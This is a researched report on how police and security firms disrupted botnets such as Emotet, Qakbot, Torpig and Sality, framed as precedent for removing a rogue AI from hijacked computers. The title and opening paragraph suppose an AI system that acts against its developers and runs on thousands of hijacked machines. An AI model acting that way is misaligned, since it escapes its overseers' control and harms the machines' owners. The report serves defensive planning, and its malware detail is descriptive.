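# Botnet takedowns and sinkholing as precedents for removing a rogue AI from hijacked computers

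## How botnets are controlled and how they are taken apart

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals or state hackers have infected with malware (malicious software) and control together without the owners' knowledge. Police, courts and security companies have cut many botnets off from the people controlling them, and in a few cases have removed the malware from victims' machines over the internet. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its developers' and operators' wishes and outside their control. Whether the same methods could remove one running on thousands of hijacked computers depends on which parts of a botnet they act on.

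### How a computer becomes a bot

Emotet, a botnet that police disrupted in January 2021, reached most of its victims through spam email with a malicious attachment or link. An FBI agent told a North Carolina judge in the Justice Department's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) that, once installed, Emotet could download other malware, such as ransomware (which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays) or programs that steal bank passwords. Torpig, which stole bank and card details, instead infected people when they visited legitimate websites that attackers had altered, according to Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues in *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (2009). Sality, which dates from 2003, attaches itself to program files and spreads with them on USB sticks and shared folders.

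Each infected computer is a "bot", and its malware needs a way to receive orders. The operators usually can't contact it directly, because most victims' computers are behind a firewall or home router that blocks connections started from outside. The malware therefore starts the connection itself, on a timer. Emotet tried to reach its servers roughly every fifteen minutes and Torpig every twenty. Qakbot, a botnet whose operators sold access to ransomware gangs, did so every one to four minutes, according to the FBI's warrant application to a California court (Justice Department, 2023). Nearly everything defenders do to a botnet exploits this timer, because a bot that keeps calling in will sooner or later reach whoever has replaced its server.

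The server that a bot contacts rarely belongs to the operators. Emotet and Qakbot both used tiered servers, layers of relays that passed encrypted messages up and down. The malware on a victim's computer held only the addresses of Tier 1. In Emotet's case these were mostly hacked web servers whose owners were unaware; in Qakbot's they were other victims' computers, on which the operators had installed an extra module. Tier 1 relayed messages to Tier 2, which the operators rented, and Tier 2 relayed them to Tier 3, where the operators controlled the botnet. An investigator who examines an infected laptop therefore usually finds the addresses of other victims' machines, and has to work up through the tiers from there.

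### Fixed lists, computed addresses and peers

The simplest way for malware to find its command servers (the servers that send it orders) is to carry a list of them. Emotet's list had dozens of IP addresses, the numbers used to route traffic to devices on the internet, and Qakbot's had 10 to 20. The malware tries each entry in turn until a server answers. Defenders can read the list once they have a sample of the malware, but the servers may be in many countries.

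A domain generation algorithm replaces the list with a calculation. Domain names are the readable addresses, such as those ending in .com, that the internet's directory translates into IP addresses. Torpig computed a new name each week from the date and tried it with the endings .com, .net and .biz. If none of them worked, it tried a name computed for that day, then a few names from its configuration file. Every bot tried the same names in the same order, so the operators needed to own only one of them. Blocking a single name achieves little, since the bots move on to the next. But anyone who reconstructs the calculation can work out the coming week's names and register them first.

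A peer-to-peer botnet needs no central command server, because the bots pass orders to one another. In the Sality botnet, each bot kept a list of "super peers", infected machines that others could reach directly from the internet, and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. Europol, the EU's police agency, said of this design that "disrupting individual parts of the infrastructure does not necessarily bring down the wider network" (TechCentral.ie, *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet*). Outsiders could join the network, because the bots accepted as a peer any publicly reachable machine that gave the right replies, as CrowdStrike, the security company that led the technical side of the takedown, explains in *Peer Pressure* (2026).

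Some recent botnets combine designs: Glassworm had four separate control channels, as CrowdStrike recounts in *Disrupting Glassworm*.

### Seizing servers and domains

Police can seize the servers that control a botnet, or have domain registration companies point the botnet's domain names elsewhere. When the servers are in one cooperative country, this can be quick and have a very large effect. In June 2026, the Dutch police and the Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026) acted against 200 servers that controlled at least 17 million infected devices. Operation Endgame, an international police campaign, shut down or disrupted more than 100 servers in May 2024 and seized over 2,000 domains, according to ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*.

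Seizing a botnet's control servers stops the operators from sending commands through them, but the malware remains on every infected device and keeps trying to connect. If the operators still have one working channel, they can use it to send the bots a new list of servers.

Computed addresses make seizure laborious. One long-running takedown had required defenders to block or seize over 2.4 million domain names, according to *News & Insights*, the news page of Shadowserver, a nonprofit that collects infection data and passes it to people who can act on it. Some computed names also belong to innocent website owners. To avoid harming them in the takedown of Avalanche, a criminal platform that served 20 kinds of malware, investigators had to sort thousands of registered names by hand. *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* describes a model that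 did the sorting with 97.6% accuracy, so some names still need human review. Earlier takedowns were less careful. In *Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) judged most of the takedowns that private companies were then carrying out to be ad hoc.

### Sinkholing

A sinkhole is a server that defenders run to receive connections from bots. Redirecting bots to it cuts them off from the criminals' orders and shows defenders their IP addresses. Defenders usually do this by taking over the domain names that the malware contacts, but Shadowserver's *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports* (2022) also lists rerouting internet traffic and feeding false entries into peer-to-peer networks.

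The Torpig study shows how the method works and how it can fail. Stone-Gross and colleagues, computer scientists in Santa Barbara, noticed that the criminals had not registered all of the domains their bots would contact in the future. They bought the .com and .net names for three weeks beginning on January 25, 2009, and set up a web server there that the bots accepted as genuine. The researchers had to send each bot a valid acknowledgement, or it would have moved on to the .biz names, which the criminals already held. Ten days in, the researchers lost control when the criminals distributed a new version of Torpig that calculated addresses differently. The update came through Mebroot, a second piece of malware on the same computers, which had its own servers that the researchers had not captured.

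Defenders attack a peer-to-peer botnet through the list of other bots that each bot keeps. On August 31, 2026, CrowdStrike, working with the FBI and other agencies, invalidated the real entries in Sality's peer lists and inserted its own sinkholes. It started with the super peers, which it could reach directly. Most bots were behind firewalls or routers, so it had to wait for them to contact a sinkhole during their regular checks. Meanwhile, police in four countries took down the web addresses from which bots could still have downloaded new malware.

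A sinkhole receives whatever the malware was built to send, which can include people's passwords and card numbers. The Torpig researchers collected almost 70 GB of victims' data, including the logins to hundreds of thousands of web accounts. *Sinkholes and Internet Hygiene*, from abuse.ch, discusses the legal problem of holding such data. In the Emotet and Qakbot operations, the FBI promised the courts that the police servers would be a "dead end" that recorded the bots' IP addresses and routing information but no content.

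A computer that contacts a sinkhole is still running the malware, along with anything else the malware installed. For eight years Sality's main payload was a program that watches the clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses and replaces them with the criminal's own. CrowdStrike warns that malware already installed on Sality's victims remains active after the takedown, so a victim's payment can still go to the criminal. Infections that nobody removes fade slowly. The FBI sinkholed VPNFilter, malware for home and small-office routers, in 2018. Trend Micro, a security company, reported over 14,000 infected networks in the first two months and 5,447 after more than two years. It expected the remaining infections to last until people replaced the devices, and warned that another group could take them over in the meantime. Bots from Avalanche, which police disrupted in 2016, were still contacting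 sinkholes in 2022.

### Sending the bots a new configuration, or an uninstaller

Defenders who control one of a botnet's command servers can also send the bots updates. In the Emotet operation, the police replaced the malware's update with a file that changed its encryption keys and swapped its list of criminal servers for police ones. This is harder to undo than redirecting a domain name, because the operators can't regain contact with the bot by setting up new servers. However, the file reaches a computer only when the machine is on and contacts the server, and the malware stays installed.

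Remote uninstallation makes the malware shut down or delete itself. The FBI did this to Qakbot in August 2023 by ordering the bots to download a file. Other malware may remain on the computer afterwards. The FBI told the court that its file would not remove ransomware or password-stealing programs that Qakbot had already installed. For US computers, the FBI needed a warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which lets one judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts.

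Both methods change software on computers without their owners' consent, and researchers have held back for that reason. The Torpig team could have sent the bots a blank configuration file, which might have stopped some of the thefts, but decided not to because nobody could be sure how the change would affect, say, a hospital server. In the Qakbot case, the FBI addressed this risk by testing its files extensively beforehand and examining their source code for side effects.

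There is also a technical limit, because some malware accepts only updates signed with the operators' private key. Sality checks its payloads this way, which is probably why the 2026 operation isolated the bots and left the cleaning to others. CrowdStrike could pose as a peer, but it could not forge the operators' signature.

### Telling owners, arresting operators

Owners still have to do most of the cleaning, and first they have to learn that their machines are infected. A line in a Shadowserver report gives the time a bot called in, its IP address and port, its network, country and city, and the name of the infection. A national response team looks up which provider holds the address, the provider works out which customer was using it, and the customer, with luck, reads the message and runs an antivirus scan or resets the device. When it announced the Emotet operation, the Justice Department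 said the FBI had alerted more than 20 US hosting providers and the authorities in more than 50 countries to hacked servers. After the Qakbot uninstallation, Shadowserver circulated records of over 700,000 infections from the criminals' database so that owners could look for whatever else Qakbot had left behind. None of this forces owners to act, and judging by the VPNFilter figures, many don't.

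Arrests deal with a different problem, the operators' ability to start again. Hackers who stay free can sometimes rebuild after losing their servers, as the US broadcaster KTVZ noted in its account of the Emotet court records. Emotet returned in the last quarter of 2021, less than a year after its takedown, when bots in another botnet, Trickbot, downloaded new copies of it. But an arrest doesn't clean computers that are already infected, and it may not stop the malware from spreading. Sality copied itself from file to file without its operator's help, so his arrest alone would not have stopped the spread.

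### Why addresses are not computers

Takedown reports usually give a botnet's size, often as a count of IP addresses. Researchers could count Torpig's infected machines more accurately because each bot sent an identifier computed mainly from its hard disk. Over ten days, Stone-Gross and colleagues counted 182,800 infected machines and 1,247,642 IP addresses, almost seven times as many. Internet providers often change a customer's address, so a single laptop can appear under several. An IP count can also be too low. A home router gives all the devices behind it one shared address, as the FBI noted in a footnote to its Qakbot application, so three infected computers in one house would be counted as one.

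The gap between the number of machines and the number of IP addresses widens over time. More than 75% of the Torpig machines had appeared within the first 48 hours, while the number of addresses kept rising linearly to the end. Within any hour, the two counts differed by only 1.3% on average, since few computers change address that quickly. Counting addresses over one hour therefore gives a fair estimate of the machines online at that time, but counting them over months does not.

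Even a perfect count of machines depends on the period it covers. A total gathered over time includes computers that their owners have since cleaned, thrown away or switched off. Of Torpig's 182,800 machines, a median of 49,272 were online at once, with a peak at 9 a.m. Pacific time, when people in both the United States and Europe had their computers on. The figure of 700,000 computers for Qakbot was also a total gathered over time, of IP addresses that the FBI collected between September 2022 and June 2023.

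Sality shows how widely measures of a botnet's size can differ. Europol linked over 11 million IP addresses to it over the years and put its peak at up to one million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). CrowdStrike counted a little over 15,000 infected machines at the time of the takedown. The gap between the first and last figures does not show that 99.9% of Sality's victims had been cured by then.

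## Emotet, 2021: a police file delivered as a malware update

Emotet's operators could change the software on every infected computer by putting a new file on one of their servers and waiting for the computers to fetch it. In January 2021, police in several countries took control of those servers and did the same with a file of their own.

### From stealing bank logins to selling access

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a banking trojan, a program that poses as something harmless and steals people's online banking details. Its operators later turned it into a loader, a program that installs other programs, and hired it out to other criminals, such as gangs that wanted to put ransomware on office computers. According to *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a press release from Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, Emotet spread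 the Ryuk ransomware and TrickBot, another banking trojan with its own botnet. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* also names Qakbot.

Victims received a Word document, or a link to one, disguised as an invoice, a shipping notice or information about COVID-19. The document prompted them to enable macros (small programs inside a document), and the macro then installed Emotet. The malware also hijacked real email conversations and faked the sender's address to match (nic.at, *CERT.at provides support after Emotet takedown*, 2021), so a message could look like a colleague's next reply. Emotet spread from the first few computers to others on the same network. Its code kept changing, so antivirus programs that look for known code had more trouble spotting it.

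In 2017 Emotet disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million, some of it for replacement computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* cites an estimate by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that clean-up cost state and local governments up to $1 million per incident. German police counted at least €14.5 million in damage in Germany. Worldwide estimates are much looser, ranging from hundreds of millions of dollars to the $2 billion that a Ukrainian police officer mentioned in a video of a raid.

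### Mapping the servers

Preparing the takeover took nearly two and a half years. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and prosecutors in Frankfurt opened their case in August 2018, according to BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021), a blog post that summarises the BKA's announcement. According to *Gefangen im Netz* (2022), a talk by Linda Bertram, one of the prosecutors, the case began with a server in Brazil from which computers were downloading Emotet-related malware. Anyone could read the server's log files, and these pointed to a machine in Germany that was part of Emotet's infrastructure. The prosecutors had that machine monitored, but this produced no useful leads. The BKA found better ones by analysing the malware itself, and investigators went on to intercept the traffic of many other servers.

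Other countries began their own investigations of Emotet. The FBI's case began when the North Carolina school system called the bureau's local field office. In March 2020, Canada's federal police started Project CIPHER, in which they developed techniques for seizing digital evidence that all the partners could use, according to the RCMP (2021). The Dutch police found that some servers were used to keep control of existing victims and resell their data, some to infect new victims, and others to keep police and security companies away, according to a Dutch police statement that Privacy-Web republished. Two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands.

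Eurojust named eight countries in the final operation: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine. The U.S. Department of Justice also thanked Sweden. The partners had to act at the same time, because the operators could have used any part of the network they kept to rebuild the rest. Pandemic travel restrictions made this harder. Europol and Eurojust ran operations centres with some officers on site and others on video calls.

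The partners acted on January 26, 2021. German police seized 17 servers in Germany, and at their request the authorities in the Netherlands, Lithuania and Ukraine seized more. In Ukraine, investigators also took control of Emotet's infrastructure from one of its suspected operators. WeLiveSecurity (2021) reported that Britain's National Crime Agency put the number of servers taken offline at about 700.

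But the police could not shut down every control server, because they needed some to keep quarantining infected computers, as the journalist Brian Krebs pointed out on Krebs on Security (2021). He reported that about 98 Emotet control servers were active before January 25, according to Roman Hüssy, who runs a public list of such servers. On January 27 the list showed 20, and Krebs could not tell which of them now belonged to the police. The number of servers seized, which most announcements lead with, is therefore a poor measure of an operation like this one.

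### Replacing the update

FBI agent Blair Newman described the next steps in an affidavit that the Justice Department submitted to a North Carolina court on February 22, 2021. The operators' control panels were on the Tier 3 servers, behind the two layers of relays. The operators could use the panels to tell a computer to install a customer's malware or download a newer version of Emotet.

The foreign police who worked with the FBI gained access to some of the Tier 2 and Tier 3 servers in their own countries and could see the IP addresses of the computers communicating with them. They could be fairly sure those computers were infected, because only a computer running Emotet had both the list of relays and the encryption keys needed to reach the upper tiers.

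They could also change what the servers handed out. Emotet's operators stored the current version of the malware there, and police in one country replaced it with a file of their own. The FBI did not have to break into anyone's computer to deliver it, because each bot fetched the file during what Newman called "an already-programmed Emotet update". (Newman still asked for a warrant, in case a court treated the FBI and its foreign partners as one team.)

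The file gave the bot a new server list and new encryption keys to keep the criminals from regaining control. The list made the bot call the police's dead-end servers instead of the criminals' relays, and because the keys had changed, the criminals could not have read its messages even if they had intercepted them.

The file was still largely Emotet. In a blog post for the security company Malwarebytes, Hasherezade and Segura (2021) found that it loaded a program very similar to the criminals' version, with the usual tricks to confuse researchers. If it was not yet installed, it installed itself under a random name, as Emotet did, and then contacted a sinkhole. The familiar design also helped with removal, because the file replaced the old version as an update, ran from the same location on the disk, and could later clean up after itself there.

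All of this relied on Emotet's bots accepting software from whoever controlled the upper-tier servers. After January 26, the police controlled them. Sality's bots, by contrast, checked each file for the operators' signature.

### How many computers received the file

The FBI's figures make the operation look like a failure in the United States. Foreign police had identified the IP addresses of about 1.6 million computers worldwide that appeared to have been infected between April 1, 2020 and January 22, 2021. Over 45,000 of them appeared to be in the United States. From January 26 to February 19, only about 2,000 US computers received the police file, about 4% of the 45,000. By then the last of three earlier warrants had expired, and Newman asked for two more weeks.

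The 4% understates what the operation achieved, mainly because 45,000 is the wrong number to divide by. It counts computers that had contacted an Emotet server at some time in a period of nearly ten months, although Newman described them as currently infected. Some owners would have removed the malware or replaced the computer by the end of that period. The police could only deliver the file to a computer that was still infected, switched on and contacting an Emotet server.

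Changing IP addresses probably inflated the 45,000 as well, since the investigators identified infected computers by their addresses. If Torpig's ten-day ratio of almost seven addresses per machine held for Emotet, 45,000 addresses would be about 6,600 computers, and the file would have reached about 30% of them. This is only an illustration, because Emotet infected many companies and public bodies, whose addresses tend to change less often than a household's and can each be shared by many computers. The 2,000 could also include some double counting, though less, because it covers under four weeks.

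An infected computer that was left on throughout those weeks and tried to reach a server every fifteen minutes would have made more than 2,000 attempts. A computer that never got the file was therefore most likely clean, out of use or unable to reach a server that the police controlled. The raids may have caused some of the failures to connect by removing relays on the computers' lists. A computer that couldn't connect was also out of the criminals' reach, at least until they had a working server it could find.

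The worldwide figures have the same problem. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reported that German police had redirected more than 50,000 computers to their servers by April 16, about 3% of the 1.6 million. Neither SearchSecurity nor Bertram, who also used the 50,000 figure, specified whether it covers the whole world. The proportions are consistent with a worldwide count, since the 2,000 US computers would be 4% of the 50,000 and the United States had about 3% of the 1.6 million addresses.

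Press reports gave a far higher number. SecurityWeek wrote that roughly one million computers were getting rid of Emotet. That figure most likely comes from the Dutch police's statement that Emotet was known to have infected more than a million computers, which is not the number that received the file. The BKA's 50,000 is the better guide because it counts computers that contacted the police servers.

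### The deletion on April 25

The police file also contained a timer. At 1 p.m. on April 25, 2021, by the computer's own clock, the malware would shut down and remove the settings that started it. The first researcher to spot the date misreported it as March 25 because the code counts months from zero, making April month three.

Until the deadline, the program kept checking the time while it continued to contact the police server. After the deadline, it ran the removal routine. A computer that was off that day would still run the routine later, because the program checked the date each time it started.

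Emotet could start itself in two ways. If the victim had administrator rights, it ran as a Windows service, a program that the system starts in the background. Otherwise it used an entry in the Windows registry, the system's settings database, that launched it when the user logged in. The police file deleted both the service and the registry entry, since either might be present, and then ended its own process.

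It was also supposed to move its program file to the temporary files folder, but Hasherezade and Segura found a mistake in the code. The police's developers wanted Windows only to suggest an unused file name, but they passed a 0 instead of a 1, so Windows also created an empty file with that name. The move then failed because the name was taken. The analysts considered this harmless, because nothing would start the program again.

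The criminals' Emotet file therefore stayed on the disk. Bertram described it as "in quarantine" after April 25, with no running process and no way to restart. To help owners find it, on April 16 the BKA had published a YARA signature, a search pattern that security software can use to recognise a particular file.

A bigger problem was that the police file removed none of the programs Emotet had already installed for its customers. Newman told the court this, and WaterISAC made the same point to water companies in *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) when the timer went off. An office that had received TrickBot through Emotet in 2020 still had it in May 2021 unless someone had removed it. Krebs warned that cleaning up after Emotet could mean completely rebuilding the affected computers.

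The removal also worked only on computers that had received the file, so headlines about uninstalling "all remaining" infections were too strong. A month after the takeover, Trend Micro had seen no activity from Emotet's operators but was still finding leftover infections, which it expected to disappear gradually.

It is less clear what happened on US computers. In February, Newman told the judge about the new keys and server list but did not mention a timed removal. Hasherezade and Segura treated the file with the timer as the one in the affidavit, which would mean that the roughly 2,000 US recipients had the timer too. WaterISAC, citing the news site BleepingComputer, said it was somewhat uncertain whether the removal included US devices. Either way, the FBI did not run the removal. Europol told SearchSecurity that the BKA had led the April action and Europol had played no part. German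 lawyers debated whether the BKA had the power to do it.

### Why the police waited three months

Police could have made the file delete Emotet as soon as it arrived. Hasherezade and Segura guessed that the delay gave system administrators time to examine their computers and check for other infections. The BKA gave a similar explanation. When SearchSecurity asked, a spokesperson pointed to the agency's January 27 press release, which said the police had to identify the affected systems to secure evidence and to let users clean their computers completely.

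If the police had deleted the malware on the first day, infected computers would have stopped contacting the police server, and the police would have had less evidence and less chance of finding the computers' owners. Deleting Emotet would also have removed a visible sign of trouble from computers that might still have had ransomware or a password stealer on them.

During the wait, the BKA passed the addresses to Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which alerted the internet providers. Outside Germany, the authorities sent the information through the network of computer emergency response teams, national and sectoral groups that help organisations deal with attacks. Austria's team was still helping with the clean-up in March. The Dutch police had also found 600,000 stolen email addresses with passwords and set up a website where people could check whether theirs was among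 them.

Delaying the deletion gave the police time to warn owners but made them less certain how many computers they had cleaned. Jérôme Segura, one of the two analysts, told Duo that the police would know how many computers had received the update, but that the uninstall routine might not have run on all of them. He cited the long gap between delivery and deletion, and said antivirus products might also be a factor.

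### Suspects in Ukraine

Accounts of the arrests differ. On the day of the announcement, Ukraine's national police said they had identified two Ukrainian citizens who kept the infrastructure running. Krebs's sources spoke of several arrests in Europe. PortSwigger's *Malware-as-a-Service trailblazer finally zapped out of existence* reported that police had arrested two Ukrainian residents on suspicion of orchestrating Emotet. The Ukrainian police also published a video of officers searching a home and seizing cash, computer equipment and what looked like bars of gold or silver.

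Bertram's slides from July 2022 mention no arrests. For Ukraine, they list searches at the homes or premises of one suspect and two witnesses, followed by interviews. She was a prosecutor on the case and in a position to know, but slides are brief and her list may be incomplete. A cautious reading is that police questioned people who ran servers for Emotet, and that reports of its leaders being caught went beyond the evidence.

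Investigators widely believed the core group was in Russia, which did not take part in the takeover. A month later, Trend Micro wrote that it was still unclear which members of the gang were in custody and what resources the others had to start again. It described the gang as well connected and well funded.

### The return through TrickBot

Emotet came back less than ten months after the takeover. On November 15, 2021, Luca Ebach, a researcher at the German security company G Data, reported that TrickBot bots the company was tracking had tried to download a file that its systems identified as Emotet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Emotet Is Back and Is Deadlier Than Ever!* quotes his post and reports that the new samples had code similar to that of the malware police took down in January. The next day the BSI (2021) warned that several sources had seen a new variant arriving on computers already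 infected with TrickBot.

TrickBot, which Emotet had installed on its victims' computers before the takeover, now installed Emotet. The police operation had cut Emotet's operators off from their bots, but the police file had not affected TrickBot's separate servers and bots. Torpig's operators had regained control of their bots by a similar indirect route in 2009.

TrickBot was available for this because earlier attempts to stop it had not dismantled it. In October 2020, Microsoft used trademark law against it, and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, targeted it at around the same time. Krebs noted that TrickBot was still running on the day police announced the Emotet takeover.

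TrickBot's role in Emotet's return does not show who was behind it. TrickBot's operators must at least have allowed their network to be used, and they had reason to want a former supplier back. But botnet operators also sell installations to anyone who pays, so Emotet's old leaders could have been TrickBot's customers this time. Whoever brought Emotet back had the old code, or something close to it, which suggests they had access to the original group.

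Whoever they were, they soon stopped depending on TrickBot alone. In the title of an updated warning, the BSI reported that Emotet spam was going out again, so the malware could once more look for victims by its old method. These warnings date from the first weeks, when nobody could know how far the new network would grow.

Police eventually went after TrickBot in Operation Endgame, in May 2024. Heise's *Operation Endgame* reported that the operation was aimed mainly at the groups behind six malware families, which did not include Emotet: TrickBot, IcedID, SystemBC, Bumblebee, Smokeloader and Pikabot. Investigators linked the six to at least 15 ransomware groups. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, described the operation as a joint effort that followed the separate takedowns of Emotet and Qakbot and combined seven investigations into different suspects and botnets. Acting against several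 loaders at once makes it harder for the operators of one to return through another, as Emotet's did in 2021.

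## Qakbot, 2023: taking over the relay machines and uninstalling the malware

Qakbot was one of the programs that Emotet installed for paying customers, and it kept running for two and a half years after police took over Emotet. In August 2023 the FBI took over Qakbot and made infected computers shut the malware down. The FBI got into the computers that Qakbot's administrators used, whereas in the Emotet case it had relied on foreign police who controlled some of the upper-tier servers.

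### A supplier to ransomware gangs

Qakbot dates from around 2007. It began as a program for stealing information and bank logins and later became mainly a way to deliver other malware, according to Shadowserver's *Qakbot Botnet Disruption* (2023). Most victims caught it from spam email. Eckardt's *QakBot Takedown Payload Analysis* (2023), written for the German security company G Data, describes two add-ons that helped Qakbot spread. One stole emails and address books from Outlook, which gave the operators new targets and made their next spam more convincing. The other tried weak passwords on computers in the same network and copied Qakbot onto any it could log in to.

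The administrators gave ransomware groups access to infected computers and took a share of what the victims paid. In October 2022, for example, a New York law firm paid a ransom of about 15.6 bitcoin. Exactly 10% of that went the same day to the man prosecutors call Qakbot's leader, according to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Forfeiture* (2025). Records on one administrator's computer listed fees for ransoms paid between October 2021 and April 2023. Victims paid about $58 million in those ransoms, and the administrators received only part of it.

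Estimates of the total harm differ. On August 21, 2023, the FBI told a California court that the hundreds of victims it had identified had lost tens of millions of dollars. Eight days later, the US Department of Justice put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars in the headline of *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

### Victims' computers as relays

Qakbot's Tier 1 relays were victims' computers. According to the US Department of Justice's warrant application to that court, the administrators had turned them into relays by installing an extra "supernode" module. Every one to four minutes, each bot tried the 10 to 20 relays on its list in order until one answered.

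The administrators rented the Tier 2 and Tier 3 servers, which were all outside the United States, while some of the relays were in the country. Police can usually get access to a rented server by serving a court order on the hosting company, but each relay belonged to a victim who probably didn't know it was passing on criminals' messages. Switching off the relays would also have made the other bots harder to clean, because the bots' lists contained only relay addresses.

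### Inside the administrators' computers

The FBI could use the relays because it had the administrators' encryption keys. It told the court that it had gained access to much of Qakbot's infrastructure, including the administrators' computers, and so knew the keys. The FBI did not explain in its application how it got in. Attorney General Merrick Garland said his department had "hacked Qakbot's infrastructure".

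The FBI had this access for at least two months before it acted. In June 2023 it was testing servers it had found through the administrators' computers. Eight of these were support servers in the United States, separate from the three tiers, and on August 23 the FBI applied for a warrant to copy them in full, according to the US Department of Justice's *Application for Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (2023). The administrators appeared to be using one to check whether a dozen antivirus programs would catch their malware. Two others appeared to hold email stolen from companies, 333 GB on one and 55 GB on the other.

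Secureworks, a security company that had been watching the botnet, found that besides using the right encryption, a server needed a certificate for signing messages before it could interact with infected computers. According to Secureworks' *Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot*, the replacement servers that appeared during the operation seemed to have such certificates. The FBI presumably got them through the same access. CrowdStrike did not have access to the signing key for Sality, so it could not send that botnet an uninstaller.

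### The four steps

The FBI's plan had four steps:

1. The FBI would identify the computers then serving as Tier 1 relays, using information it had already collected.
2. An FBI computer would contact each relay, using Qakbot's own commands and keys, and tell it to replace its supernode module with one the FBI had written. The new module had a new encryption key, so the administrators could no longer communicate with the relay.
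3. The FBI would tell the relays to pass messages to an FBI server instead of to Tier 2.
4. When an infected computer next called in, its message would reach the FBI server, which would tell it to download the uninstaller.

The FBI changed the key before redirecting the relays. If it had redirected them first, the administrators might have been able to direct them back. Because the relays stayed switched on, ordinary bots needed no new server list and kept contacting the same relays, which now led to the FBI. During the operation, the FBI was therefore using victims' computers to pass messages, much as the criminals had.

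This method was more active than replacing Emotet's update. The FBI contacted the relays itself and waited only for the other computers in the botnet to make contact.

At 23:27 UTC on August 25, outside analysts at Secureworks detected the botnet sending out code that stopped Qakbot. At about the same time, the criminals' back-end servers stopped responding and some replacement servers appeared. The FBI announced the operation four days later.

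### What the warrant allowed

The FBI intended its file to reach infected computers worldwide, but the warrant covered only those in the United States. To meet the conditions of Rule 41(b)(6)(B), the FBI named ten judicial districts and argued that the computers counted as damaged because Qakbot had impaired their data, programs and systems.

The FBI asked the judge for fourteen days to act, and for permission to do so at any hour because infected computers might connect at any time. It could copy Qakbot's encryption keys and server lists from those computers, along with the IP addresses and routing information that would show whether a computer was still under the criminals' control. It could not collect the owners' files or messages, and it could change only what it had described to the judge.

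The FBI also asked to delay notifying owners for up to thirty days after the operation. It argued that news of the warrant would probably reach Qakbot's administrators, who could then destroy evidence, warn others or flee.

### How the uninstaller stopped Qakbot

Eckardt found that the file's payload, a library of about 11 kilobytes, contained only the code needed to stop a running copy of Qakbot. The FBI's server sent it with an existing Qakbot command that runs code inside the malware's own process.

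The FBI's library first had to work out the name of Qakbot's "named pipe", a channel that Windows programs use to exchange messages. Qakbot uses different names on every computer, computing them from the computer's name, the serial number of the C: drive and the user's name so that they stay the same each time it starts. The library repeated this calculation to get the pipe's name. Qakbot's components used the pipe to communicate, and one of the seven commands it accepted there was an order to shut down. The library sent that command and Qakbot exited.

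Stopping malware does not usually remove it, because most malware leaves an entry in the Windows registry that starts it again after a reboot. Qakbot, however, deleted its registry entry and its file on the disk when it started, to make the infection harder to find. According to Secureworks, it set itself up to start again only when it detected the user shutting the computer down. The command to stop Qakbot bypassed this step, so nothing was left to start it after a reboot. Eckardt thought the operators had probably designed the command for updates, when a new copy of Qakbot stops the old one.

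The Justice Department announced that Qakbot's code was "being deleted from victim computers". That was a fair description of the result, but the FBI's uninstaller only stopped the copy that was still running. Qakbot had already removed its own file from the disk.

The FBI did not delay Qakbot's removal as German police had delayed Emotet's, by three months. It had less need to, because it already had a list of victims' addresses and its server recorded the address of each computer that connected. Owners could therefore still learn about the infection after Qakbot was gone.

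### Where the uninstaller failed

Within a week, Eckardt had found two cases in which the uninstaller did not work. The first was on some older Windows 7 and 8 machines that lacked the Visual C++ runtime, a Microsoft component. The FBI's developers had built the library to use the computer's copy of the runtime instead of including one, so the uninstaller crashed on those machines.

The second case involved computers with old versions of Qakbot. The command that delivered the uninstaller first appeared in November 2022, and earlier versions did not support it and replied with an error code. In G Data's tests, the server ignored the error and kept sending the same command. A computer might still have had an old version because it had been off for a long time or because an update had failed.

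Eckardt considered both problems minor. Most people had Windows 10 or 11 by then, and a surviving copy of Qakbot either could not find a working server or was talking to one that the police controlled. The second reason holds only while the police keep control of those servers. In principle, a cleaned office computer could also have caught Qakbot again from an infected one on the same network, through the add-on that tried weak passwords. Neither Eckardt nor Secureworks reported a case of this.

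Both mistakes limited how many computers the uninstaller could clean. Neither analysis found that the uninstaller damaged anything else on a computer, which was the risk the FBI had told the judge it was testing for.

### How many computers the FBI cleaned

Of the more than 700,000 computers on the FBI's list, over 200,000 appeared to be in the United States. The Justice Department did not say how many had downloaded the uninstaller. In the Emotet operation, the number of computers listed differed greatly from the number reached.

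There are reasons to expect a better ratio for Qakbot. Its bots called in every one to four minutes, compared with about fifteen for Emotet, so a computer that was on for an eight-hour working day would have made at least 120 attempts to connect. The FBI also kept the relays working, while the Emotet raids may have disabled some of the addresses that bots were trying to reach. The FBI described the 200,000 US computers as currently infected, though its data ended on June 15, ten weeks before the operation.

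Shadowserver sent its data on past infections to 201 national response teams to help owners find the other malware that the FBI had left in place, according to the US Department of Justice's *Resources for Victims of the Qakbot Malware*. The FBI also gave stolen logins to Have I Been Pwned, a free website where people can check whether their passwords have leaked, and the Dutch police set up a similar site.

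### Seizing the ransom money

The administrators' computers also led the FBI to their money. On one of them, agents found a file called "license.txt" with information about cryptocurrency wallets, in a folder that Windows normally uses for system updates, according to the US Department of Justice's *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant* (2023). In the affidavit, an agent said they believed someone had chosen the name and folder to hide the file. Another file, "payments.txt", listed ransomware victims, dates and the bitcoin the administrators had received for each.

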